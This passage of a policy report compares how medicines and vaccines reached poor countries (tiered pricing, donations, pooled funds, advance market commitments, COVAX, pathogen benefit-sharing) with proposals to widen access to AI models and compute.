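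Inequality within a country can leave out far more people. Suppose the poor country has 100,000 well-off patients who would each pay up to $550, and 900,000 others who would each pay up to $80. If the company must set one price for the whole country, it makes a profit of $50 million at $550 but only $30 million at $80. It will therefore charge $550, and nine in ten patients will go without the drug, even though they would have paid more than it costs to make. If every patient could instead pay up to the average, $127, the company would charge that and sell to everyone.

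In a 2002 study of 13 countries, the economist E. V. Wong found that medicine prices were higher in more unequal countries and that average income had no significant effect (cited in Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011, *A win-win solution?*). A company could offer public clinics a lower price, but many poor people buy their medicines privately. In India and the Philippines, private sales made up more than 70% of the market for tuberculosis drugs.

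### Discounts on AIDS drugs

Drug companies did little tiered pricing before 2000. Danzon and Towse cite a study of 15 AIDS drugs in 18 countries, where prices from 1995 to 1999 averaged 85% of the US list price and a fifth were above it. They mainly blame leakage between markets. Traders can buy a drug where it is cheap and resell it where it is expensive, and governments can point to a low foreign price when they set their own. In the example above, the company would lose its whole $25 million gain if 11% of its rich-country patients got the drug for $100.

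The Accelerating Access Initiative was the first large attempt to change this. In May 2000, five UN organisations and five drug companies agreed to work together to make AIDS drugs cheaper in developing countries, and a sixth company joined later. Each government drew up a treatment plan with UN help and then negotiated with the companies one at a time. Six months after the launch, the Médecins Sans Frontières Access Campaign counted one country with a deal, Senegal, where about 900 patients were expected to benefit.

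The World Health Organization's progress report *Accelerating Access Initiative* (2002) describes the initiative's first two years. Eighty countries had expressed interest and 19 had signed supply agreements. Some prices in the poorest countries had fallen to 10–20% of the level in industrialised countries. By the end of 2001, about 27,000 people in the 19 countries had gained access to treatment, almost ten times as many as before but a tiny fraction of the 6 million in need.

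The WHO called the number of beneficiaries "disappointingly low". A year's supply of drugs still cost more than the average annual output per person in many of the poorest countries, and only six of the 19 governments could commit to paying the full cost. The WHO also argued that the price cuts had persuaded donors to pay for treatment by making it look feasible. That is plausible, but generic AIDS drugs came onto the market in the same two years, and the WHO called competition from them a critical factor.

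In *Global strategies to reduce the price of antiretroviral medicines*, Waning, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) analysed 7,253 purchases made from 2002 to 2007, largely with donors' money. They compared the prices of 18 discounted brand-name products with those of their generic versions, adjusting for factors such as order size and the buyer's income group. Fifteen of the discounted brands cost between 23% and 498% more than the generic. Two cost much less, including Abbott's combination of lopinavir and ritonavir, which had little generic competition at the time.

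Moon and colleagues tracked the price of Abbott's drug. From 2002 to 2009, Abbott kept its price for African and least-developed countries at $500 a year. In August 2009 a generic became available at $470, and within weeks Abbott cut its price to $440. Countries outside the lowest tier had to negotiate their own prices. Honduras paid $7,775 in 2006, about six times as much as Brazil, although Brazil's income per person was four times as high. Brazil was a bigger customer and could credibly threaten a compulsory licence.

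Even a large discount can leave the price well above cost. Gilead charged $84,000 for a course of its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in the United States and $900 in Egypt, India and Pakistan. Generic companies could have sold it at a profit for $150 to $300, according to *Profits First, Health Second*.

Tiered prices did better where the market was too small to attract several manufacturers. Eli Lilly sold two drugs for resistant tuberculosis at a preferential price through a WHO programme that approved fewer than 50,000 treatments in nine years. One of them, cycloserine, cost $0.14 a capsule in 2001. Lilly stopped making it in 2008, and the generic replacements cost at least four times as much.

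Danzon and Towse would probably answer that companies charge too much in poor countries because low prices become public. They propose confidential rebates. Traders would see only a common list price, richer governments would have no low price to cite, and an independent auditor could check the deals. This might well help middle-income countries, whose prices richer governments are most likely to copy. But fear of publicity doesn't explain Abbott's lowest tier, where the price was public throughout and fell only when a rival undercut it. Danzon and Towse also accept that compulsory licences may be important if generic companies have lower costs, or if originators charge more than marginal cost even when markets are separate. The figures from Waning and colleagues suggest that at least one of these conditions was common.

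Both sides had interests in the dispute. Towse directed the Office of Health Economics, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as an industry think tank. Moon's co-authors included staff of Médecins Sans Frontières, which campaigns for generics.

### Giving the product away

Some companies have gone further and charged nothing. The best-known success is Merck's donation of ivermectin (Mectizan) for river blindness. In 1987 Merck promised to give as much as patients needed for as long as they needed it, and Colombia, Mexico, Niger and other countries have since eliminated the disease. Conditions were unusually favourable because one or two doses a year are enough, village volunteers can hand them out, and the patients could never have paid for the drug. *Innovative Approaches to Increase Access to Medicines in Developing Countries* cites critics who argue that long-term donations are unsustainable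 without technical, economic and political support.

Bristol-Myers Squibb's donation of money started much worse. In May 1999 the company promised $100 million over five years to fight AIDS in five southern African countries. By July 2000, according to Treatment Action Group's *An African AIDS Aid Chronology* (2000), the *Wall Street Journal* was reporting that the company had found the money harder to give than to pledge, and that a recipient had found that it came with many conditions.

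### Cheaper plans for AI

In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues doubted that tiered pricing would do much to improve access to AI. Some developers were reportedly losing money even at the single world price of $20 a month. Customers in rich countries could also use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, to pretend to be in a poor country.

OpenAI tried it anyway that August, launching a cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, in India. Go costs about 399 rupees ($4.50) a month there and $8 in the United States, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT Go goes global*. OpenAI extended it to 170 more countries and then, in January 2026, to everywhere it offers ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*, 2026). Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025 got the first 12 months free.

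The low price applies only to a weaker plan. When Go launched, the stronger ChatGPT Plus cost 1,999 rupees in India, Storyboard18 reported. That is about $22.50 at the same exchange rate, slightly more than Americans paid. This pricing limits the VPN problem, because an American who needs the stronger plan gains little by pretending to be in India. OpenAI can also check where a payment card was issued and close an account that breaks the rules, whereas a drug company can't recall a pill that a trader has resold.

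Competition seems to push these prices down, as it did with AIDS drugs. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in August 2026, some Indian subscribers who tried to cancel Go got an offer of three months at 99 rupees a month after they complained about the price and named Google's Gemini as their alternative. Google had already given Indian students a free year of its AI Pro plan. Such offers are partly a way to win customers, and they are temporary. OpenAI's free year ended in November 2026 for the first Indians who took it.

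Some of the most generous terms have gone to rich buyers. In September 2026, OpenAI offered American federal, state, local and tribal governments a waiver of ChatGPT's licence fee, normally $15 per user a month, and half-price usage (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). South Korea's government is testing a free AI service for all 52 million of its citizens, due to run until 2030. The government requires half of the models to be Korean (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). Sellers give discounts to customers who might otherwise buy elsewhere, and a large government can switch sellers more easily than a village school can.

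Discounts for particular uses might reach poor people more reliably than national prices. Gilead sold liposomal amphotericin B to developing countries for $18 a vial to treat visceral leishmaniasis, a deadly parasitic disease, when the British price was $153. AI developers could offer similar discounts to schools, clinics and research institutes, and Dennis and colleagues mention that some already give free access or support to projects for social good. But somebody has to decide which uses qualify, and Gilead didn't offer its low price to people with HIV who needed the drug for a fungal infection.

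### What each use costs

A year's supply of a pill costs about the same to make for every patient, but the cost of serving an AI user depends on what the user does. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes computation. A chatbot may answer a question in one step. An agent, a model that carries out a long task largely by itself, works in many steps, and at each one it has to take account of its instructions, the files and the results so far.

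Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes. A chat answer that requires reading 1,000 tokens and writing 1,000 then costs about one cent. An agent that repairs a program in 100 steps, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each step, costs $6, more than 500 times as much. Developers can reduce the cost of rereading by storing earlier work, but a large gap remains. OpenAI's terms for American governments fit this pattern, waiving the whole licence fee but only half of the usage charge.

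A freelance programmer in a low-income country might want a coding agent to work on clients' software for much of the day. That would probably require one of OpenAI's Pro plans, which include its coding agent, Codex. The plans currently cost $100, $200 or $500 a month, and the more expensive ones allow more use, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The table compares the annual price of each plan with $1,145, the highest average annual income a low-income country could have under the World Bank definition that Dennis and colleagues use.

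| ChatGPT plan | Price per month | Price per year | Share of $1,145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, at the Indian price | $4.50 | $54 | 5% |
| Go, at the US price | $8 | $96 | 8% |
| Plus | $20 | $240 | 21% |
| Pro 100 | $100 | $1,200 | 105% |
| Pro 200 | $200 | $2,400 | 210% |
| Pro 500 | $500 | $6,000 | 524% |

Even the cheapest Pro plan, at $100 a month, costs more than the average person earns in any low-income country. A programmer with foreign clients may earn several times the average and find the plan well worth paying for, but a teacher who wants an agent to prepare materials for a whole school probably couldn't afford it.

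A plan's price can also stay the same while the customer gets less. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that OpenAI is halving the usage included in its $200 plan and moving existing subscribers to the lower limit from 30 October 2026. OpenAI says the lower allowance reflects more efficient models, so subscribers may still get as much done. If they don't, they are in effect paying up to twice as much for the same work.

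How much tiered pricing could lower the price of agents depends on the size of the mark-up, which developers don't publish. If $60 of a $100 plan pays for compute, the developer could sell it in Malawi for $60 without losing money, but not for $10. The cost of a given task is falling fast, so the work that today's agents do may become affordable within a few years, even if the newest agents remain expensive.

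Chip shortages raise the cost further. When a data centre is full, a developer could have sold every discounted hour of computing at full price. OpenAI already reserves the right to restrict Go users temporarily when demand is high. Offering cheaper access at quiet times would avoid part of this cost, since it is daytime in India when most Americans are asleep. Even then the chips may not be idle, because developers can use spare capacity to train their next models.

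## Paying for access: pooled funds and purchase commitments

If the lowest price a seller can offer is still more than a user can pay, somebody else has to pay the difference. Even generic AIDS drugs had this problem. Suppose a country of 20 million people has one million HIV patients. At Cipla's 2001 price of $350 a year, drugs for all of them would cost $350 million, or $17.50 per inhabitant, at a time when many African governments spent less than $10 per person a year on all health care. At today's price of $45, the drugs would cost $45 million, but the country would still need to pay for nurses, laboratories and clinics.

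Manufacturers, for their part, couldn't count on orders for a product, however great the need for it. From 2000 onwards, donors set up four organisations that turned much of this need into paid orders.

### How the funds buy medicines

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in 2002 and pools money from governments, foundations and companies. In each country, a committee that includes officials, charities and people affected by the diseases applies for a grant, usually for three years. Independent experts review the application. The country can then buy drugs through a shared purchasing service, which combines orders from many countries and negotiates one price. By the end of June 2026, the fund had invested $28.5 billion in HIV programmes alone, according to the Global Fund's *2026 Results Report* (2026). It has paid for all AIDS drugs in Mali for more than two decades.

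The US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), a single government's programme, started in 2003. It has spent more than $110 billion, and in 2024 it supported treatment for about 20 million people. PEPFAR and the Global Fund often pay for different parts of the same national programme, so many patients appear in both organisations' totals.

Unitaid, which France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and Britain founded in 2006, concentrates on products that have no market yet. Few children in rich countries have HIV, so drug companies had little reason to make AIDS drugs in children's doses. Unitaid paid for large orders through the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Manufacturers developed the products, and prices fell by more than half within a few years. Part of Unitaid's money comes from a French tax on airline tickets.

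Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has worked since 2000 to get childhood vaccines to poor countries. Each government picks vaccines from a menu that has grown from covering four diseases to 20, and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, buys them in bulk. *How Gavi 6.0 Can Take a Bigger Leap* (Madan Keller, Bonnifield and colleagues, 2025) explains that the poorest countries pay $0.20 a dose, and that a country's share rises with its income until it pays nearly the full cost. The paper also points out a flaw in this design. A government that decides to pay the full cost of one vaccine loses Gavi's subsidy for it, so the sensible choice is to pay a small part of the cost of every vaccine, which keeps the whole vaccination programme dependent on donors.

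### How many lives the money saved

The Global Fund credits the health programmes it supports with saving 72 million lives since 2002. For AIDS, it compares actual deaths with the number a model predicts there would have been without any prevention or treatment. For every 100 AIDS deaths in 2002 in the countries with these programmes, there were 23 in 2025, compared with 198 in the model.

The estimate of 72 million lives saved covers everyone's efforts together. The Global Fund provides 28% of international money for HIV, and governments of poorer countries spend a lot of their own. Without the fund, some patients would have got drugs from PEPFAR or their health ministry. The number of lives saved by the fund's own money must be well below 72 million, but the published figures don't show how far below.

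PEPFAR's early years allow a better test because the program concentrated on some African countries and largely left out others. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid, Holmes and colleagues, 2012) compared nine of PEPFAR's focus countries with 18 other countries, using household surveys that ask people whether their siblings are alive and, if not, when they died. Adults' odds of dying between 2004 and 2008 were about 16% lower in the focus countries than the trend elsewhere would have predicted, which amounts to roughly 740,000 deaths averted. Counting deaths from all causes avoids the problem that many death records in Africa don't mention AIDS. But the US government didn't pick the focus countries at random, so they may have differed in ways that would have lowered deaths anyway.

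Gavi has helped to vaccinate more than a billion children. ITS Rio's *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power* cites an estimate that this has prevented over 17 million future deaths. The estimate again comes from models that cover vaccinated children's later lives, so it includes many deaths that would not have happened yet even without vaccination.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

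A purchasing fund usually buys products that already exist. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to help pay for a product later, to encourage companies to develop it or build the factories to make it. For a future vaccine, donors promise to top up the price if the vaccine meets a set standard and poor countries ask for it. If no company produces a suitable vaccine, the donors pay nothing.

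The promise has to be binding because a company won't build a factory if it expects a large buyer to force the price down afterwards. Once the factory is built, the money is spent, and selling at any price above the cost of making one more dose is better than leaving the factory idle. A large buyer can use this to demand a very low price.

Five governments (Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia and Norway) and the Gates Foundation tested the idea on pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. In 2009 they committed $1.5 billion. The World Bank guaranteed the payments, so a supplier didn't have to worry about a donor changing its mind. The scheme worked as follows:

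1. Gavi estimated that poor countries would need 200 million doses a year.
2. A supplier offered to provide some of those doses every year for ten years, and reserved the same share of the $1.5 billion.
3. For each dose, Gavi and the receiving country together paid at most $3.50, the ceiling price.
4. The donors' fund added $3.50 to each of the first doses, making up to $7, until the supplier had used up its share.
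5. The supplier then had to deliver the remaining doses at the ceiling price or less.

In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses a year. This was 15% of 200 million, so each company could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That money added $3.50 a dose to the price of each company's first 64 million doses. Over ten years, each company could earn at most $1.05 billion from selling 300 million doses at the ceiling price of $3.50. Adding the $225 million brings the total to $1.275 billion, or $4.25 a dose. The same vaccines cost over $100 a dose in the United States.

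Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccines within ten years, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. To judge how much the commitment contributed, they compared these vaccines with those against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which came into use at about the same time without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the rest of the world faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine.

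They don't treat this as proof, since the two vaccines also differed in other ways, such as supply problems. Kremer also helped invent the mechanism, so he had a stake in its success.

Critics, including the sociologist Donald Light and Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the donors had overpaid. Wyeth, which Pfizer bought in October 2009, had sold an earlier version of Pfizer's vaccine since 2000, and European regulators approved GSK's vaccine three months before the donors signed. The money can't have paid to invent vaccines that were already finished or nearly finished. The donors also didn't know what a dose cost to make, so they had to guess at a fair price. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India began supplying its own pneumococcal vaccine at $2 a dose, below the $3.50 ceiling.

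The critics were right about invention, but the donors were also paying for factories and speed. Older vaccines had often taken ten years or more to get from rich countries to poor ones. Nicaragua began using Pfizer's new vaccine within a year of its approval in the United States, and Kenya began using GSK's within two years of its approval in Europe. The later Indian price suggests that the same speed could have cost less, but this is unclear because a company entering ten years later had an established market to sell to. Kremer, Levin and Snyder accept that a product close to completion needs a different contract from one that scientists have yet to invent. For a nearly finished vaccine, the contract must above all require the supplier to build enough capacity, because a subsidy per dose may reward a company for selling slowly at a good price.

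### COVAX and its place in the queue

COVAX tried to apply pooled buying to COVID-19 vaccines, which rich countries wanted just as urgently as poorer ones. Gavi, the WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, set it up in 2020. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and to cover a fifth of each participating country's population before any country received more. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries and territories.

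COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, only 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020. But COVAX delivered just over 900 million doses in 2021, less than half its goal, and many of them came late in the year as donations from countries with surplus doses.

COVAX started behind because manufacturers generally filled orders as their contracts required, and rich governments signed first. The United States ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer in July 2020. COVAX was still raising money then and did not sign with Pfizer until January 2021, for up to 40 million doses. More than 80% of Pfizer vaccine doses in the first year of the rollout went through direct deals with high-income countries, according to *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026). Nobody knew at first which vaccines would work, so rich governments could insure themselves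 by ordering several times what they needed. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute for its supply, so India's hold on exports in March 2021 hit it hard.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of the epidemic to estimate that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries in that first year if every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its population. COVAX delivered about two years late, but by the time it closed at the end of 2023 it had supplied nearly two billion doses, and Gavi credits it with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries.

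COVAX had to compete for vaccine manufacturing capacity that others had already booked, and a promise to share fairly didn't bind governments that could buy elsewhere. The earlier pneumococcal vaccine commitment had avoided this competition by paying for extra capacity set aside for poor countries.

### What the aid cuts have done

These organisations also depend on donors continuing to give. The United States provided 42% of all government health aid in 2023, according to Friends of the Global Fight's *Expanding Global Health Finance* (2025). In January 2025 the new Trump administration froze most foreign aid and later dissolved USAID, the agency that ran much of it. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain also announced cuts.

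Gavi sought donor funding for an $11.9 billion budget for 2026–2030 and had secured a little over $9 billion by mid-2025. The Biden administration had pledged $1.58 billion, but the Trump administration said it would pay nothing. Donors pledged $11.3 billion to the Global Fund in November 2025, against a target of $18 billion. The fund had already cut $1.4 billion from grants that countries were in the middle of spending.

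Researchers soon modelled the possible damage. In *The Lancet HIV*, Ten Brink, Martin-Hughes and colleagues (2025) estimated between 0.8 million and 2.9 million extra HIV-related deaths across 26 countries by 2030. The high figure assumes that PEPFAR stops with nothing to replace it. In *The Lancet*, Cavalcanti, de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and colleagues (2025) considered all of USAID's work. They measured how death rates in 133 countries and territories had moved with USAID funding since 2001, then projected that deep cuts would lead to 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. This estimate assumes that the past link between aid and death rates was mostly causal and that other funders wouldn't step in.

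The first measured results are much less severe for people already on treatment. In countries where the Global Fund invests, 25.6 million people were on HIV treatment in 2024, according to EECA Platform's *Global Fund 2025 Results Report*, and 26.9 million in 2025, according to the fund's new report. The list of countries can change from year to year, but the share of people with HIV who were on treatment also rose, from 79% to 80%.

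Treatment held up partly because officials protected it. The US government exempted life-saving HIV treatment from the freeze, though clinics still faced disruption, and Congress refused to cancel $400 million of PEPFAR's money in July 2025. Nigeria and Uganda raised their health budgets. South Africa also promised more money, but only a fraction of the roughly $460 million a year it stood to lose from PEPFAR.

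Prevention suffered more. The Global Fund reports that some countries scaled back HIV testing and prevention in 2025, and that many ran short of essential malaria medicines. Someone who caught HIV that year because a clinic had closed may not fall ill for several years, so most of the harm does not appear in the 2025 death figures. In the United Nations' *United to end AIDS* (2026), the Secretary-General describes progress against HIV as real but increasingly vulnerable to declines in external funding.

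Donors have found ways to make their promises harder to withdraw. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation sells bonds to investors and gives the money to Gavi at once, while donor governments sign legally binding pledges to repay the bonds over many years. This protects the spending when governments change, but it spends future aid budgets in advance. Madan Keller and colleagues note that Norway's latest pledge of 8 billion kroner to Gavi includes 3 billion it already owed through these bonds. A dedicated tax, such as the airline levy, also helps because it raises money without a new pledge each time.

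### Funds and chip pools for AI

Several proposals would copy these arrangements for AI, mostly to pay for compute. Their ambitions are much larger than their budgets:

| Scheme | What it pays for or would pay for | Money committed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ITS Rio's compute alliance | Shared computing power, regional centres and training | None announced |
| UN global AI fund | Basic compute, data and skills in countries that have the least | None announced; the target is $3 billion |
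| Regional chip pools urged at Bridgetown | Shared chips for countries with little compute | None announced, and no target |
| Horizon1000 | AI tools in 1,000 African clinics | Up to $50 million, including technology and support |

ITS Rio's proposal is the closest to Gavi's model. Governments, technology companies and foundations would make multi-year pledges. Poor countries would pay a share that grows with their income, and regional centres would offer computing power and technical help. ITS Rio also suggests "compute bonds", modelled on the vaccine bonds.

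Two parts of this design fit AI badly. First, Gavi's bulk orders lower prices because vaccine makers have high fixed costs and want large, steady sales. Makers of advanced chips already have more orders than they can easily fill, and the largest technology companies each spend several billion dollars a month on data centres. A new alliance would be a small customer with little bargaining power. Like COVAX, it could end up waiting for capacity that richer buyers had reserved.

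Second, a bond spreads the cost of a purchase over many years, which makes sense for a vaccine that protects a child for life. An AI chip may be out of date in about five years, so governments that repaid compute bonds over 20 years could spend most of that time paying for obsolete chips. Borrowing for buildings and power lines, which last longer, would be easier to justify.

The plan for a UN fund has advanced slowly. In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to guarantee every country a minimum of AI capacity. Member states agreed only to request a report on voluntary ways to pay for it (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). That report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), sorts countries into five tiers, from almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to building leading models (tier 4). It argues that private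 investors will mostly avoid the lowest two tiers because the returns are too low for the risk. For these tiers, it recommends a small amount of local compute, with cloud services for the rest. The initial target was $1 billion to $3 billion to move countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

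In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres settled on $3 billion for the fund, which he called less than 1% of a single technology company's yearly revenue (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations, but in late November allAfrica (2026) still described the fund as a proposal. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money. The UN is also a weak host at present. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) recounts Guterres's warning in January that unpaid contributions had put the organisation at risk of "imminent financial collapse".

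Shared among 40 countries, $3 billion would come to $75 million each. ITS Rio cites a cost of $70 million for a three-month training run of one large language model, so each country could train about one model, and not a frontier one. The same money would achieve much more if countries adapted open models and rented computing time. But $3 billion is also slightly more than Gavi's shortfall, so a donor government with that sum to spend would have to explain why it chose AI capacity over vaccines, which prevent deaths at a low and fairly well-known cost. Technology companies would face this objection less directly, and Guterres has aimed his appeal partly at them. The equity that AI companies have pledged to good causes could in principle pay for the whole fund.

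On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed that governments, businesses and charities give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The summit's closing statement urged more investment but named no sum. A regional pool suits small states such as Barbados, which couldn't keep a large data centre busy alone. Members would have to agree where to put the chips and who uses them first. The host government could also cut the others off in a crisis, much as India did with vaccines.

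In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed up to $50 million to Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI into 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda and continuing in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) describes a patient who talks to an AI application before visiting a clinic, where the doctor receives a summary. The commitment is modest, at no more than $50,000 per clinic, though Bill Gates called it "just the beginning". It combines funding, technology and technical support. Without a breakdown, it is hard to tell how much is cash and how much is OpenAI's own services, which cost the company less than their list price.

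Velasco and colleagues list other sources of money for AI in poorer countries, including Current AI, a coalition that started with $400 million for open datasets and tools, and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that leaders proposed in April 2025. They also studied nine international funds, including Gavi and the Global Fund, and found two recurring weaknesses. Companies that sell to a fund may gain influence over it, and a fund that relies on a few large donors may follow their changing priorities. They suggest capping each contributor to an AI fund at 20% of the votes and each supplier at 25% of the compute purchases. Supplier influence is harder to avoid when a supplier is also a founding donor, as OpenAI is in Horizon1000.

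The largest purchases may come from a fund that already exists. The Global Fund spent about $170 million over four years on software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, more than three times the maximum for Horizon1000. It has extended the software to over 20 countries, including Chad, where the software reads scans in refugee camps that have no radiologists. The fund could buy the software without a new AI institution because it already had grants, health workers and a clear medical purpose.

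An advance market commitment for AI would make most sense for products that richer markets don't demand, such as tools in the many African languages and Caribbean creoles where AI models still perform far worse. Donors could promise to add $2 a year for each of the first ten million pupils who use a reading tutor in Hausa, provided that an independent trial shows it works and schools choose to pay something themselves. That would cost at most $20 million a year. But the complaint that donors paid too much for nearly finished vaccines would apply even more strongly here, because the next general-purpose model might work well in Hausa anyway. Vaccine contracts could run for ten years because the product changed little, but an AI contract would need to be much shorter and to reward improvements in pupils' reading rather than the use of a particular model.

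### Electricity, skills and institutions

Many people who work on these schemes doubt that access to models or chips is the main obstacle. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, said at the launch meeting for Horizon1000 that many primary care clinics have no electricity or internet connection. He considers building the tools easier than training people to use them and then stopping technology companies from hiring those people away. Guterres said in Shanghai in July that a third of humanity is still offline (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). In 2024, 84% of the least-developed countries had no national AI strategy.

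Power is an even firmer limit on local data centres. Velasco and colleagues argue that poor countries should usually build data centres after or alongside new power supplies. They also warn that money for AI could be taken from schools and clinics, and that waiting may save money because the technology keeps getting cheaper. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, adds that many governments are too deeply in debt for costly AI industries. He sees a better opportunity in improving governance so that businesses can use existing AI.

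People made a similar objection to AIDS treatment around 2000, when many experts believed that African health systems were too weak to deliver it. The systems were weak, but treatment did not have to wait, because the Global Fund and PEPFAR paid for clinics, laboratories and staff as well as pills. Gavi's budget for everything other than vaccines has also grown, from $1.8 billion for 2011–2015 to a proposed $5.2 billion for 2026–2030. A shortage of skills and electricity is therefore partly a reason to fund them. This argument is weaker for AI in one respect, because the urgency of AIDS persuaded donors to build whatever the drugs required, and few uses of AI are as urgent.

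How much model access matters also depends on how people use the model. Suppose a clinic sees 12,000 patients a year and a chatbot's answers cost 10 cents per patient, or $1,200 a year. If solar power and an internet connection cost $2,000 and training and support cost $5,000, free access to the model would remove only about 15% of the total cost. But if each patient's case needed an agent to work through a long record at $6 per patient, the model would cost $72,000 a year, roughly ten times as much as everything else.

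## Trading cooperation for a share of the benefits

Donors who fund a clinic can stop, and the clinic can't make them continue. A bargain gives the recipient some leverage, because each side has something the other needs and can withhold it if the other breaks the agreement. In global health, poorer countries can often offer samples of new viruses, which scientists need to track how the viruses change and to make vaccines. Many new viruses first turn up in countries that can't afford the vaccines. In the resulting trade, which lawyers call access and benefit-sharing, a country hands over its samples, and whoever makes a product from them owes something in return.

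### Indonesia withholds its flu virus

For decades, countries sent flu samples to laboratories that work with the WHO, and vaccine companies could use them for free. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infected people but killed more than half of those known to have caught it. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* reports that Indonesia apparently stopped because an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that it was providing the raw material for products it couldn't afford.

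The refusal lasted for most of 2007, although Indonesia began sending some samples again in September. The tactic was dangerous because researchers study H5N1 samples for changes that might let the virus spread easily between people. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* warned that withholding samples could endanger public health worldwide. Indonesians were at particular risk, since such a change might well have appeared in their country first. But the refusal brought other governments to negotiate. In the panel discussion *One world, one health*, the researcher Peter Horby says it had a positive effect because it forced people to think about sharing the results of research fairly.

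### The influenza framework

In 2011, after four years of talks, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic. The framework isn't a treaty, so it relies on two standard contracts. One sets the terms on which laboratories in the WHO's flu network exchange samples. The other is between the WHO and an outside user of these samples, such as a vaccine company. Under it, a vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine, reserve at least 10% for the WHO to buy at an affordable price, supply antiviral drugs on similar terms, or license manufacturers in developing countries.

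The percentages apply to "real-time" production, meaning output as it leaves the factory. If a company that promised to donate 10% makes 50 million doses in the first month, the WHO gets 5 million of them that month. COVAX had no such right and had to wait behind customers who had ordered earlier.

Companies that use the network also pay a yearly Partnership Contribution. The WHO's page *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the WHO has collected $350 million, signed more than 100 contracts, and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, along with up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The payments have averaged roughly $25 million a year since they began in 2012. This money is useful for laboratories and disease surveillance, but it's a small sum for an industry that sells billions of dollars of flu vaccine each year.

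The vaccine promise is worth far more than the payments, but it is untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. (The WHO distributed donated vaccine to poorer countries in the 2009 pandemic, before the contracts existed.) The contracts bind companies but not the governments of the countries where their factories are, so a government could take the first doses for its own citizens. Some companies have received samples without signing the second contract. A company that can work from a virus's published genetic sequence may not need a physical sample, and then it has no reason to sign.

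This kind of trade is hard to enforce because the country hands over its sample now, while the company may not have to deliver for decades. Enforcement is easier with flu because the virus keeps changing. A company that broke its promise would soon need new samples from the same network, so it has a reason to keep its word that would be missing in a single exchange.

### The Pandemic Agreement's pathogen system

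After COVID-19, governments tried to extend the flu bargain to other diseases. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Article 12, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), establishes the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System, or PABS. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests. It would have to donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the manufacturer's size and type. The WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need.

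If every manufacturer had been part of such a system in the first year of COVID-19 vaccination, it would have provided 20% of that year's 9 billion doses, starting with the first batches. That is 1.8 billion doses, about twice what COVAX delivered in 2021. It would still have been less than an equal share, since about half of the world's people live in the 92 countries and territories for which COVAX's donors bought doses.

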